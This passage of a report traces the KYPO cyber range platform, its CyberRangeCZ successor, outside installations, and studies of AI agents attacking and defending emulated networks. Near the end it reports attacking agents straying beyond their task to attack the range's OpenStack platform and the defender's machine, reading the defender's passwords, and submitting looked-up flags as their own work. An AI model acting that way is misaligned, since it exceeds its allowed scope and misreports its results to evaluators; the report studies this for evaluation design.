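The university later ran an exercise for the electricity producer ČEZ on KYPO CRP. This shows that a team with years of practice could run an exercise on the platform, but not that the public version contains everything the team used. Masaryk University's *KYPO Cybersecurity Services* offers exercises separately from the platform, which is consistent with much of an exercise coming from the organisers.

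### What the European projects did with the platform

CONCORDIA's involvement is the most clearly documented. Besides the release, it offered all its partners the platform for developing and running courses, and the open format for exchanging them. It reported that its members were already using this approach among themselves. It also promoted open content in a focus group on cyber ranges within the wider network of pilot projects. The announcements don't give the number of partners that installed the platform or the number of scenarios they exchanged.

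Masaryk University also took part in CyberSec4Europe, another of the four pilots. KYPO's account of the two projects lists the open-source release as the university's contribution. This is weak evidence that CyberSec4Europe itself used the platform, especially since CONCORDIA's announcements credit the release to CONCORDIA alone.

The main source for the other two projects is Masaryk University's 2023 anniversary history. According to the history, the team joined REWIRE to help create training for the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, which describes the typical jobs in the field and the skills they need. It joined CHESS to exchange knowledge and cybersecurity training with Estonia. The history doesn't mention a particular course, class or installation, so it isn't enough to count either project as another test of KYPO CRP, though both may well have used the platform because it was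 made for training people.

### The plans of April 2023

CONCORDIA ended in March 2023. On 14 April, the university published ambitious plans for KYPO CRP, including a foundation to govern the platform, a marketplace for scenarios and support for commercial clouds. These plans have had uneven results so far.

The university was looking into creating a foundation to steer the platform's growth, negotiate at the highest levels and find money for development. It hoped that bodies such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre would then adopt the platform. There is no sign that the foundation was created or that either body adopted KYPO CRP. Active development under that name ended.

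A foundation would have made sense then. A research grant pays for new features for a few years, but someone has to keep fixing the software after the money runs out, and a permissive licence doesn't oblige users to help.

The planned marketplace would let users find scenarios, Ansible roles and other building blocks directly from the platform and download them for free. A selected group of administrators would manage the collection, and automatic checks would keep its quality high.

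KYPO's public GitLab repositories contain trainings that anyone can copy. This achieves the basic aim of free, editable content, but the repositories are not the curated marketplace that the university described.

A European marketplace for cyber range scenarios did appear elsewhere. *ACTING* (2026) describes a platform where providers publish scenarios, tabletop exercises and training modules, and customers find them, negotiate and place requests. Providers have to supply their own ranges because ACTING doesn't include one. KYPO's plan differed mainly in that users would have downloaded files and run them on their own installations instead of arranging services with other organisations. No public document links ACTING to KYPO's plan.

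The university's plan to support the major commercial cloud providers, starting with Amazon Web Services (AWS), got furthest. Ten months after the plan, on 15 February 2024, the developers published the first version of an AWS driver for KYPO. piwheels' *kypo-aws-lib* (2024) lists 17 versions up to 5 December 2024. Nine of them came out in the first four weeks, and there was a six-month gap between May and November.

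The first KYPO had also used a driver, which translated its requests into OpenNebula's commands. The AWS driver made KYPO CRP less dependent on OpenStack by the end of its life, although KYPO's public installation scripts are for OpenStack only.

Users could already run KYPO Lite on a rented machine in Google's cloud, but it creates all its sandboxes inside that one machine. With a driver, the platform can request each machine directly from the provider.

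The versions on piwheels show that developers wrote and repeatedly revised the code, but not that anyone taught a class on AWS with it. AWS restricts attacks that could harm other customers, regardless of how the machines are started, so some scenarios would still need a private cloud. The 2023 plan also mentioned Microsoft Azure, but there is no sign of a driver for it.

### The CyberRangeCZ Platform

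CyberRangeCZ began as a brand name for the university's services, which ran on the KYPO CRP software. The 2023 anniversary history introduced it as a "physical and virtual space" for large exercises, technology testing and community events. Later the software took the name too. Masaryk University now describes the CyberRangeCZ Platform as KYPO CRP's "enhanced" successor and directs users to it.

The university gives no date for the change of name, but the developers probably switched from KYPO to CyberRangeCZ in the first half of 2025. The last KYPO version of the AWS driver came out on 5 December 2024, and piwheels listed nothing newer in July 2025. CyberRangeCZ's *Python Commons*, a library that several parts of the new platform share, was uploaded using Python 3.12.9, so the upload can't predate that version's release in February 2025. These dates apply only to the two libraries, and work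 on other parts may have stopped earlier or continued longer.

Four of the new platform's packages are available from PyPI, the main public index of Python software:

| Package | Version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `crczp-aws-lib` | 1.0.3 | Creates sandboxes on AWS |
| `crczp-openstack-lib` | 1.0.1 | Creates sandboxes on OpenStack |
| `crczp-python-commons` | 1.0.1 | Code shared by the cloud drivers and other parts |
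| `crczp-topology-definition` | 2.0.0 | Defines the format of topology files |

The code clearly descends from KYPO. The description of Masaryk University's *KYPO Python Commons* says it contains common classes for "Python-base KYPO projects". The new library's description repeats the sentence, including the misspelling "Python-base", but replaces "KYPO" with "crczp". Both libraries have a `cloud_commons` component for the cloud drivers. The old code is on the university's GitLab server, while the new library's description links to a `crczp` account on GitHub.

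Support for AWS is the clearest addition to the KYPO CRP, the version most institutions know, although work on it began under the old name. CyberRangeCZ's AWS driver plugs into the sandbox service and sends requests through Amazon's Python library. A separate driver still supports OpenStack.

Some of the package descriptions are out of date. The one for CyberRangeCZ's *Openstack cloud driver* still mentions Heat, the OpenStack tool that KYPO CRP had replaced with Terraform. Reading the code or trying the platform would show what the successor can do better than the word "enhanced", which could mean anything from a new design to a few bug fixes.

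CyberRangeCZ's ownership is less clear than KYPO CRP's was. The brand started at Masaryk University, but *Cybersecurity*, a page by the Brno area's promoter #brnoregion, names the KYPO CRP range and laboratory as examples of the infrastructure that CyberSecurityHubcz builds. Masaryk University, Brno University of Technology and the Czech Technical University in Prague founded this hub in 2020. Its first tasks, according to Czech Universities' *MUNI, CVUT and BUT established an institute focused on cybersecurity*, were to set up a European digital innovation hub and an authority for certifying the security of new technologies. Neither task involves owning a cyber range, and the hub couldn't have built the original laboratory, which opened five years before the hub was founded. The hub may help run or fund the platform today, but that isn't enough to call it the owner.

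The packages' PyPI pages don't state a licence. The MIT licence allows the developers to combine KYPO's code with new parts under different terms if they keep the original notice, so an institution should check the licence file in each repository before building on the successor. Either way, the KYPO CRP code that the university published stays under the MIT licence.

Masaryk University promises that the successor "maintains compatibility", but this could mean several things. Old sandbox and training definitions might work without changes, the platform might accept the same requests as before from scripts that create sandboxes, or operators might be able to upgrade an existing installation without losing its users and records.

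Old sandbox definitions have the best chance of still working, because the successor keeps a package for topology files. But the package is at version 2.0.0, and by common convention a new first digit indicates changes that can break older software. Here it may reflect only the new name or a newer version of Python. CyberRangeCZ's *CyberRange Topology definition* gives an example setup for Python 3.12 but does not list changes to the format.

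Python programs that use KYPO's libraries directly will need at least small changes. The old shared library keeps its code in a folder called `kypo`, but the new AWS driver uses `crczp`, so programs that import the old name won't find the code.

Building a public training such as *Junior Hacker* from the same commit on both platforms would be a simple way to test the promised compatibility. If the machines, addresses, installed software and expected answers matched, instructors could be fairly confident that similar definitions would also work on both. No one appears to have published such a comparison. Some institutions have stayed with the older software. Bokri, for example, installed KYPO CRP in Belgium in November 2025, when CyberRangeCZ packages were probably already available.

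### CITADEL Range

Masaryk University's cyber range work has also moved towards defence with CITADEL Range, a project for European armed forces that runs from November 2025 to April 2029. The project is led by CR14, an Estonian foundation, and partly funded by the European Defence Fund. CybExer (2026), an Estonian company in the project, gives the total budget as €60.4 million, of which the EU pays €48 million, and reports 39 participating organisations from 18 countries.

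According to Masaryk University's *CITADEL Range*, the Institute of Computer Science does the university's share of the work. Belgium's Royal Military Academy lists the CyberSecurity Hub as a partner but not Masaryk University, so the university may be taking part through the hub.

The project is developing tools that armed forces can add to their existing cyber ranges, not a new range. The tools are for tasks such as holding classified exercises across borders and accrediting ranges and trainees. According to KIOS's *CITADEL Range*, there will be seven such products, connected through a common protocol. The partners also plan a shared language for describing exercises. KYPO's sandbox definitions do something similar for a single platform, but the shared language has to work on ranges from many different makers.

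CybExer leads the project's AI work, which is meant to produce an AI Red team, an AI Blue team, and tools that create content, moderate exercises and analyse the results. Scripted exercises take a long time to write and become predictable once a team has seen them, and the company expects AI to make harder and more frequent training affordable. In July 2026 the AI teams and tools were still at the planning stage.

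None of the project's descriptions names KYPO CRP or the CyberRangeCZ Platform as a component. Cylab, the Belgian laboratory where Bokri tested KYPO, shows Bokri's article below the project description on its *CITADEL Range* page, but probably only because the page collects the laboratory's posts about cyber ranges. The page also shows articles about a visit to a range in Ottawa and setting up a small Linux router, and Bokri's article doesn't mention CITADEL Range.

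The university could still connect its platform to the project's tools. The project's products are meant to work with existing ranges, so a successful protocol would make the connection easier even if nobody in the project used KYPO's code.

### The CYBER-EDU centre

In September 2026, the university's Faculty of Informatics started CYBER-EDU, a centre for cybersecurity education and training that runs until December 2030. The Czech Ministry of the Interior, which paid for the original KYPO project, is funding the centre. The faculty's partners are Brno University of Technology, the University of Hradec Králové and the University of Defence.

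The centre will concentrate on people at the start of their careers. Its main products will be software tools that use AI for advanced training, according to Masaryk University's *Cybersecurity Education and Training Research Center (CYBER-EDU)*. NÚKIB, the police, the fire service, the prison service and the Ministry of Defence will help apply the results. The planned work covers hands-on training, which needs something like a cyber range, and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an incident and may not need virtual machines.

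The project description doesn't name a platform. CyberRangeCZ would be an obvious choice for the hands-on part, given Masaryk University's history with it, but the centre could also use the Cyber Arena, Brno University of Technology's own platform, which that university already uses for training.

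## What other institutions found when they ran KYPO

The most detailed outside accounts of installing KYPO CRP come from Brno University of Technology and from Cylab, the cybersecurity laboratory of Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Both got the platform to work. The evidence is mainly two student theses, a few short papers and a blog post, so it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how often they occur.

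### Brno University of Technology, 2021

In *Building Open Source Cyber Range To Teach Cyber Security*, Lieskovan and Hajný (2021) compared the open-source ranges then available. They considered only open-source software because anyone can obtain it, which they thought essential for raising awareness of cyber defence. They built a range in their university's laboratory with KYPO and OpenStack, used it in a degree programme and stress-tested it.

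The university was also planning its own range, the Cyber Arena. Stodulka (2021) stress-tested the cloud software for it in *Start Building Your Own Cyber Range*, and the university bought servers based on the results. The Cyber Arena has since become the university's training platform, so the 2021 work isn't evidence that the university kept using KYPO.

The bachelor's thesis *Bezpečnostní cvičení na platformě OpenStack* (Fišarová, 2021), which Lieskovan supervised, describes the difficulties of installing KYPO. Fišarová used three virtual machines with a total of 16 processors, 52.5 GB of memory and 660 GB of disk space. One was for KYPO's own services and the other two were for OpenStack.

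She first chose Packstack, a tool that sets up OpenStack on a single machine. But Packstack didn't support the type of console KYPO needed at the time, and changing one component meant reinstalling all of them. KYPO's developers had also changed their recommendation from CentOS, the version of Linux she had picked, to Ubuntu. She switched to Ubuntu and to Kolla-Ansible, which runs OpenStack's services in containers. Cylab also used Kolla-Ansible four years later.

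The next problem was that KYPO's installer looked up the OpenStack security group by the name `default`, but the cloud had two groups with that name, one of them hidden from users. Fišarová had to replace the name with the group's unique identifier in two files. The installer also failed to create a firewall rule that later steps relied on, so she added it by hand. She discovered some mistakes in the OpenStack configuration only after installing KYPO on top of it, and she ended up deploying OpenStack several times.

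After that, the platform worked. KYPO's demonstration training took about ten minutes to build and ran as intended.

She could not, however, import a sandbox definition from outside KYPO. The version she used could read definitions from only one GitLab repository, which the operator had to specify during installation, so she deployed the platform again with her own repository. When the import failed, the KYPO team suspected that the definition had the wrong structure. She then put a copy of KYPO's demonstration training, which had worked before, in the same repository, but the platform couldn't find the training's main file. The team concluded that KYPO probably had a bug, and she finished the thesis without a solution.

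That was a serious fault, because teachers need to run more than the developers' demonstration. But the open-source release was barely six months old, and other people have since imported their own definitions, including Snellings, who used a public GitLab repository in 2023. Bokri built a new training in 2025. The developers also replaced the installation method in 2022, so new users are unlikely to encounter exactly the same errors.

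Fišarová's more general finding is less outdated. She thought neither OpenStack nor KYPO was especially complicated to install, but that the two had to fit together precisely. In her view, a fully working installation still required the KYPO team's cooperation.

### Connecting a sandbox to another range

CONCORDIA had recommended that institutions share scenario files instead of connecting their ranges. But some things are hard to share as files, such as a satellite simulator or a collection of medical records that has to stay in one place. In a master's thesis written with Cylab, Snellings looked for a way to connect ranges, which is called federation, so that KYPO's trainees could reach such systems over a network.

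Snellings installed KYPO Lite, the single-machine version, on a desktop computer. The installer could stop near the end with a timeout error, which could be fixed by removing the last commands from its script and running them by hand. After the machine restarted, everything in the cloud stayed off until the user entered another command. The sandbox routers ran Debian 9, which was so old by then that its normal package source no longer worked.

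The connection is an encrypted tunnel made with OpenVPN, an open-source program. One end is on the sandbox's router, since traffic to outside addresses already passes through it. The two ends share a secret key. One end waits for the other to contact it, and then traffic can flow in both directions. Snellings automated most of this with an Ansible role. An author adds the role to the playbook, and the role installs OpenVPN on the router, copies the key and starts the tunnel while the platform builds the sandbox.

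Writing the settings by hand becomes tedious with more than two ranges, so Snellings also wrote a Python script. The operator lists the ranges, their addresses and the connections between them, and the script generates the keys, port numbers and settings for each range. By default, every range connects directly to every other, so *n* ranges need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tunnels, or 45 for ten ranges. With a central gateway, ten ranges would need only ten tunnels, but a fault in the gateway would disconnect them all from one another.

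Snellings's conclusion that no manual steps remained once the sandbox existed is true only if the sandbox makes the first contact. If the other range does, an operator has to add a route to the OpenStack router so that the traffic can reach the sandbox. Nobody can prepare this route in advance, because KYPO assigns random addresses to the sandbox's router and its management access node (MAN). The operator will probably have to change the route after each rebuild of the sandbox.

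The partners also have to agree on their internal addresses. If two ranges both use 192.168.20.0/24, a router can't determine which one a message is for, so institutions can't load the same scenario everywhere and connect the copies. Snellings had a related problem after setting up two tunnels to the same network. The sandbox's router used the wrong tunnel, and Snellings had to delete a route and restart the connection.

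The role doesn't work between two sandboxes on the same KYPO installation, because their routers use the same range of addresses to reach their MANs. OpenStack's security rules also stopped the MANs from contacting one another. An operator could get around this with manual routes and three extra rules. The restriction is useful in ordinary use, because an intruder who took over one MAN on this installation shouldn't have been able to attack the others directly.

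Snellings tested the tunnel between one KYPO sandbox and an ordinary virtual machine on the same desktop computer. The tunnel worked whichever end started the connection, and machines on the far side replied to test messages. The computer couldn't run a second copy of KYPO, so Snellings assumed, but did not test, that the tunnel would connect two KYPO installations.

The assumption is reasonable, since the tunnel doesn't depend on what is at the other end. But the test left out most of what makes federation difficult in practice, such as slow connections, each institution's firewall, and administrators who have to coordinate every change.

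### Thirty sandboxes on one server

Cylab tried KYPO on a larger scale on 21 November 2025. Bokri installed OpenStack and KYPO CRP on one server with 56 logical processors, 251 GB of memory and a 1.7 TB disk. (Logical processors are the ones the operating system can see, and a single physical core often counts as two.)

The training was about Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular Java logging component. An attacker can exploit it by sending a server specially written text, which the server records and then acts on. Each trainee's sandbox had four virtual machines: one to attack from, a vulnerable web server, a router and a management node (MAN). All 30 sandboxes were built successfully, for a total of 120 machines.

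The totals in Bokri's article contain two errors, which the table corrects from the figures for a single sandbox.

| Resource | One sandbox | 30 sandboxes | Total in Bokri's article | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 4 | 120 | 90 | 56 |
| Memory | 4 GB | 120 GB | 120 GB | 251 GB |
| Disk | 41 GB | 1,230 GB | 1,312 GB | 1.7 TB |

Ninety processors would be right for three machines per sandbox, so Bokri probably forgot to count the MANs. The printed disk figure is the correct total for 32 sandboxes.

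Disk space ran out first. The sandboxes took up 1,230 GB, and the server's software, the stored disk images and four virtual machines that ran the platform and its remote access used the remaining 470 GB or so. The disk was 300 GB smaller than the 2 TB that Masaryk University specifies for production, and the extra space would have been enough for seven more sandboxes.

The MANs alone accounted for 510 GB, so an operator who wanted more sandboxes could start by checking whether the MANs need such large disks. These figures are the sizes allotted to the machines, and a newly built machine fills only part of its disk. An operator can configure OpenStack to allot more space than the server has, but machines may then run out of space during an exercise. Bokri's own suggestion was to buy more disks.

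With the processor total corrected, the sandboxes had 120 virtual processors on a server with 56 logical ones, an average of more than two per logical processor. This does no harm while most of the machines are idle, but they would slow down if all the trainees ran a demanding program at once.

The machines seem to have been mostly idle. Bokri created extra user accounts to increase the load and measured traffic on the VPN people used to reach the platform. By 2 p.m. the VPN had carried 149 KiB, or about 5 KiB per sandbox, which is less than a typical web page. Either very few people were working in the sandboxes through the VPN, or the counter missed most of the traffic.

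Bokri reported that the platform stayed stable and took the absence of incidents as a sign that every participant had managed to log in to their machines. This is weak evidence, because an unused platform would also have no incidents.

The test therefore shows that one server can build and hold enough sandboxes for a class of 30, but not that it can handle 30 people attacking web servers at once. Cylab's experience supports CONCORDIA's claim that one server is enough to start with, but Cylab did not test KYPO on more than one server.

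### Complexity, hardware and industrial systems

Some of the most useful criticism of KYPO comes from its own developers. Beuran, Vykopal and colleagues (2023), in *Capability Assessment Methodology and Comparative Analysis of Cybersecurity Training Platforms*, compared KYPO with CyTrONE, a Japanese platform, on 58 criteria. They included the main developers of both platforms, so the scores aren't independent, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their own platform's weaknesses.

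They wrote that OpenStack requires servers set aside for training and more skilled administrators than the simpler virtualisation software CyTrONE uses. In return, it gives developers many functions they would otherwise have to write themselves.

KYPO scored about 35 percentage points higher than CyTrONE for running training sessions, which includes tracking trainees' progress and detecting cheating. It scored about 18 points lower for managing the network environment, partly because CyTrONE was better at launching automated attacks during a session. Neither platform could generate background traffic without extra tools. KYPO also had no ready-made settings for firewalls or imitation malware, so an author had to write these into the playbook.

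Beuran and colleagues also proposed a simple reliability test, in which an operator creates a batch of sandboxes ten times and counts the failures. Bokri's account of a single pool of 30 sandboxes is encouraging, but one pool could easily miss a fault that appears in, say, one batch out of five.

Jimeno Miguel and Izal Azcárate (2026), in *CTF as a Service*, objected that platforms like KYPO are complex, need considerable hardware and require specialists to install and run them. They wanted to host competitions made up of separate puzzles at the Public University of Navarre, so they built a system that runs each puzzle in containers.

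They gave no measurements for KYPO, but Cylab's figures support their point about hardware. In the Log4Shell training, the router and the MAN took up more memory and disk space than the two machines the trainee worked with. This overhead matters less in an exercise with ten or twenty machines, because each sandbox still has only one MAN. An exercise on a Windows company network needs virtual machines anyway.

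I would not call the total hardware cost prohibitive, since one server held a whole class.

The stronger objection to KYPO is the skill it requires. None of the outside accounts reports how many hours installation took. Two students installed KYPO, but Fišarová needed the KYPO team's help and Snellings used only the single-machine version. Bokri mentioned no installation failures, though Cylab had already worked with the platform two years earlier. An institution without an experienced OpenStack administrator is likely to start slowly.

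*A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) makes a different criticism, that KYPO concentrates on ordinary IT and has no built-in support for industrial protocols, the formats in which equipment such as solar inverters and power plant controllers exchange commands. The paper presents a rival range that includes two such protocols, Modbus/TCP and MQTT. In its example scenario, attackers break into a home solar installation and then cause a power shortage at a military base.

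Industrial exercises are possible on KYPO even without built-in support. Its sandboxes contain ordinary virtual machines, so an exercise author can install a Modbus simulator with Ansible, and the Cyber Czech network, which ran on an earlier generation of the platform, had a segment for industrial control systems by 2017. But the author has to find or write the simulators and a model of the physical process, so that a false command to an inverter reduces the power output. An electricity company would have to budget for this work, though a university that teaches web security wouldn't need it. No outside institution has published an industrial exercise on KYPO CRP that would show how much work it takes.

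## AI attackers on Czech testbeds and on other ranges, 2022 to 2026

In January 2022, Masaryk University and the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU) started building AI-Dojo, a testbed for AI programs that attack and defend computer networks. The project ran until March 2025. The Czech Ministry of the Interior paid for it, as it had for the first KYPO. Masaryk University's *AI-Dojo* lists Pavel Čeleda, Jan Vykopal and Valdemar Švábenský among the staff, and all three had worked on KYPO or on the teaching built around it. Sebastián García was responsible for the work in Prague.

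The partners wanted to train attacking and defending programs automatically, let security staff practise alongside them, and let outside researchers enter their own programs and measure how well they did. The *AI-Dojo Project* page from Stratosphere Laboratory, CTU's security research group, describes a library of agents that play attackers, defenders and ordinary users, with the ordinary users generating harmless traffic. A person can join a game through an interactive agent.

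### Simulation before emulation

AI-Dojo's games start in a simulator and move to emulated machines later because of how reinforcement learning works. A program tries actions, receives a reward when one brings it closer to its goal, and gradually chooses the rewarded actions more often. This method is poorly suited to network break-ins, because the reward for reaching a database may come only after a long chain of correct steps, which an untrained program choosing at random almost never completes. Drašar, Ruman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* that current methods rely on "myriads of training runs", which only a simulator can reasonably supply.

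Fišarová's demonstration training took about ten minutes to build in KYPO. At that speed, building fresh sandboxes for 100,000 attempts would take nearly two years if they were built one at a time, and more than three weeks if a server like Cylab's built 30 at once. The attacks would take additional time because they involve real scans and logins. A simulator starts a new attempt by resetting some values in memory.

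Simulation is fast, but a simulated network contains only what its developers thought of. AI-Dojo's emulated stage was meant to test whether the strategies made sense on real systems. NASimEmu's agent had gone through the same check in 2023.

### CYST and NetSecGame

Drašar and colleagues compared four simulators, including one they had written themselves. Theirs was almost certainly CYST, an open-source discrete-event simulator from Drašar's group at Masaryk University. CYST schedules when each action takes effect and skips the time between events, so it can simulate a long attack in moments. The researchers paid particular attention to deployability, because an agent that works only inside its simulator is of little use to network defenders.

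The Prague group contributed NetSecEnv, the environment at the centre of AI-Dojo. It could run a scenario as a simulation on one computer or on real hosts and containers, and the same agent code worked in both. The group's later release, NetSecGame, appears to be the same environment renamed, because its server still reads a file called `netsecenv_conf.yaml`.

In NetSecGame, an agent connects to a game server and receives a description of what it knows so far, such as the machines it has found. It sends back one action and gets an updated description. Attackers can scan networks, find and exploit services, and copy data out, while defenders can watch traffic and block intruders. The experimenter sets the network, its weaknesses and the goal in a YAML file, much as a KYPO author does, but NetSecGame only models the services and installs no software. According to Stratosphere Laboratory's *NetSecGame*,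 the simulation can run millions of training steps in a fraction of the time a range of virtual machines would need.

NetSecGame also has a built-in defender that imitates a company's monitoring system. It reacts partly at random, so the same attack plan may succeed in one game and fail in the next.

Researchers from CTU and a colleague in Argentina used language models as agents without first training them in the simulator. They connected the models to NetSecGame and to Microsoft's simulator, CyberBattleSim. The best of these agents succeeded in 100% of games without a defender and in up to 53.3% in the hardest defended scenarios, according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Exploring LLMs for Cybersecurity*. They did better than the reinforcement learning agents and needed no retraining when the network changed.

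These rates are weak evidence of how often the same models could have broken into real machines, because the models only had to name an action and the simulator carried it out. The gap between the two figures is more informative. A simple defender that acts partly at random stopped the best agents about half the time, so a success rate from an undefended network does not reliably predict success on a defended one.

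### Whether AI-Dojo ran on KYPO

AI-Dojo's emulation probably ran on a lighter system of its own, although KYPO would have been an obvious choice given the shared staff and the university's years of experience with the platform. No public description of AI-Dojo mentions running the emulation on KYPO. The Prague group writes of "real hosts and containers", whereas KYPO CRP builds its sandboxes from virtual machines on OpenStack.

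A developer could have connected AI-Dojo to KYPO by writing a component that requested machines from KYPO. Drašar, Rája and colleagues' *Prostředí pro výzkum a testování umělé inteligence v kyberbezpečnosti* (2025), the university's record of the finished software, describes components with clearly defined interfaces, almost any of which a developer can replace without affecting the rest. Neither this record nor the entry for the project's user guide, Drašar, Boháček and colleagues' *Developing autonomous cybersecurity agents with the AI-Dojo platform* (2025), mentions a component for KYPO. The software's repository is the best place to look for one.

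### What changed with language models

A language model's training data includes a great deal about operating systems, network tools and known weaknesses, so it doesn't need 100,000 attempts on a range to learn that scanning comes before breaking in. An evaluator needs only enough runs to measure how often it succeeds. The studies of 2025 and 2026 used between one and about a dozen runs for each model and network. Building twelve sandboxes at ten minutes each takes two hours, so build time is not an obstacle.

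Emulation also became more important, because a language model can type any command and write its own tools. A simulator can't respond sensibly to an action its developers did not define. On an emulated network, the operating system handles the action, so an unanticipated attack works or fails for the same reasons it would on any other network.

In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had moved on from adapting public security puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI's own ranges had several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

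The most realistic test is on a network that people use. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and seven AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 hosts. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, did better than nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The AI agents reported more nonexistent weaknesses than the professionals did, and they struggled with programs that require clicking.

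The emulated networks in the studies below are far smaller than a working university network and have no real users. But evaluators can repeat trials on them, which they can't do on a working network because it changes during a test and can't be reset between attempts.

### Incalmo and its 40 networks

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break into networks where the attacker has to pass through several machines to reach the target. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic, built 40 test networks, called MHBench, with 22 to 50 hosts each. A program generated 30 of the layouts, and the researchers designed the other ten by hand, partly from public reports of real break-ins. In ten of the 40 networks the goal was to copy out important files, and in the rest it was to gain full control of particular machines.

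They set up the networks with Python and Ansible on OpenStack. This is the infrastructure in these studies most similar to that of KYPO CRP, which uses Ansible and OpenStack in the same roles.

The tools available at the time mostly failed. Models took steps irrelevant to the goal, typed commands that didn't work, and lost track of their plans as the output of earlier commands piled up. Incalmo therefore has the model choose from five general tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, instead of typing commands. Conventional programs carry out these tasks, while separate services record what the attacker has found and work out possible routes.

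Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, and the best system in which the model typed its own commands succeeded on three. Both used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

An attacker "succeeded" on a network if it reached at least one important file or machine in any of its five trials. A system that did this in only 20% of its trials would still pass a network about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Singer and colleagues also published stricter measures, and Incalmo did reasonably well on them. It succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks. But it was less thorough than the headline result suggests. Even with the five trials combined, it found every target on only nine networks and at least half of the targets on 21.

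The models' success depended mostly on the conventional programs. On a subset of ten networks, the researchers replaced the five general tasks with a list of smaller ones, and none of the ten models succeeded on any network. With the general tasks, every model succeeded on at least six of the ten networks. A range therefore measures a model together with its tools, so a score means very little unless the tools are reported with it.

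There were no defenders, and the attacks used only publicly known weaknesses. The researchers couldn't test some of OpenAI's models because the public version of the service blocked attacks. Other university groups will face the same restriction unless a developer gives them special access.

A trial could cost up to $15 in model use. The researchers calculated that testing nine systems with ten models on 40 networks, five times each, would cost up to $270,000 and take 937 days, so they ran the full set of networks for only two combinations of system and model. By the same estimates, those 400 trials cost at most $6,000 and took 21 days if they ran one after another. Neither duration includes the time to rebuild the networks.

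### Ranges with AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, added the opponent that MHBench lacked. They ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders. Their attacker used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and they worked on three kinds of infrastructure:

- two commercial practice labs from the company Hack The Box, without defenders
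- eight MHBench networks of 2 to 30 hosts, on OpenStack
- two professional exercises with about 20 and 15 hosts, on the platform of the company CYBER RANGES

Three of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES, which has an interest in showing that ranges with AI defenders are worth buying.

On the eight MHBench networks, the attacker facing no defences captured 67 of 164 flags, the planted items that prove an attacker got in. It had one hour per network and took every flag on four of the smaller ones. The attacker ran on CAI, an open-source framework. Singer and colleagues had also tested CAI, with older models, and found that it made little progress. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of CAI and partly different networks, but it suggests that by 2026 the better models could work without the elaborate support that Incalmo had provided.

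The researchers then defended two of the networks in different ways. The table shows the flags the attacker captured when Claude Opus 4.6 was also the defender.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender on every machine | One defender controlling all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 hosts | 20 of 30 | 18, 20 and 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

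The three results for a single defended machine each come from a different placement, and in one the attacker did slightly better than with no defence. With one result per placement, differences of a flag or two are probably noise. The paper's introduction says that the attacker captured 100% of the flags on the larger network before the defenders arrived, but its results show 20 of 30.

The zero flag counts suggest that the defenders stopped the attacker, but on the larger network they did so with firewall rules that made every server unreachable. The study counted only flags, so defenders were not penalized for cutting off legitimate users. A fair test of an AI defender has to check that the services still work. In Cyber Czech, a team that tried blocking all access would have lost points.

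In the professional exercises, the measure was instead the number of machines the attacker fully controlled. The defender knew the network, had administrator passwords and started 30 minutes early. In the company exercise, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines in just over four hours when there was no defender. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, it took 6 in about twelve hours, which the paper presents as a 45% reduction in machines taken. However, an earlier session without a defender had also ended with 6 machines taken, partly because some workstations crashed. The longer time is therefore better evidence than the lower count that the defender made a difference.

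That defender changed the passwords across the network but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the defender's commands. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, read the new passwords in the recorded commands and continued the attack.

The other exercise imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker took no machines in two sessions of roughly seven and five hours, each against a different defending model. It never had as much time against a defender as the roughly 48 hours, over five sessions, that it had needed to take every machine undefended. In one undefended session of about four hours, it took only three. The smaller defending model, alias2-mini, aimed much of its activity at the wrong machines, so the paper attributes the attacker's failure in that session to strong passwords and other protections already in place.

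According to the abstract, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. Several of the paper's own results fall outside that range, such as 4 of 6 flags on the small network and 11 of 13 machines in the company exercise with alias2-mini defending. The study provides good evidence that defenders can change the outcome, but it doesn't establish by how much, because each defended arrangement has only one result. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues agree that such variable behaviour needs statistical evaluation instead of single runs.

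The attackers sometimes went outside their task. When the attacking agent could not break into its intended targets, it attacked the OpenStack platform that the range runs on, the management network and the defender's computer. In one experiment the two agents shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions there, which included administrator passwords. On one of the commercial labs, an agent submitted 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 as its own work. They responded by adding rules to the attacker's instructions and putting the agents on separate machines. Such rules are weak protection because an agent can ignore them, which matters on KYPO, where the sandboxes' management nodes share a network with the platform's server.

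On the larger commercial lab, eight of ten runs with an older model ended early because connections dropped or software hung. An evaluator who counted those runs as failures would have blamed the agent for technical faults.

### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

AISI has used its ranges to track the progress of the most capable models over 2026. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the American security company for designing and building the ranges used in its research. SpecterOps also offers to host ranges and run many copies at once. It is unclear which cloud or virtualisation software AISI's ranges run on.

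| Range | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
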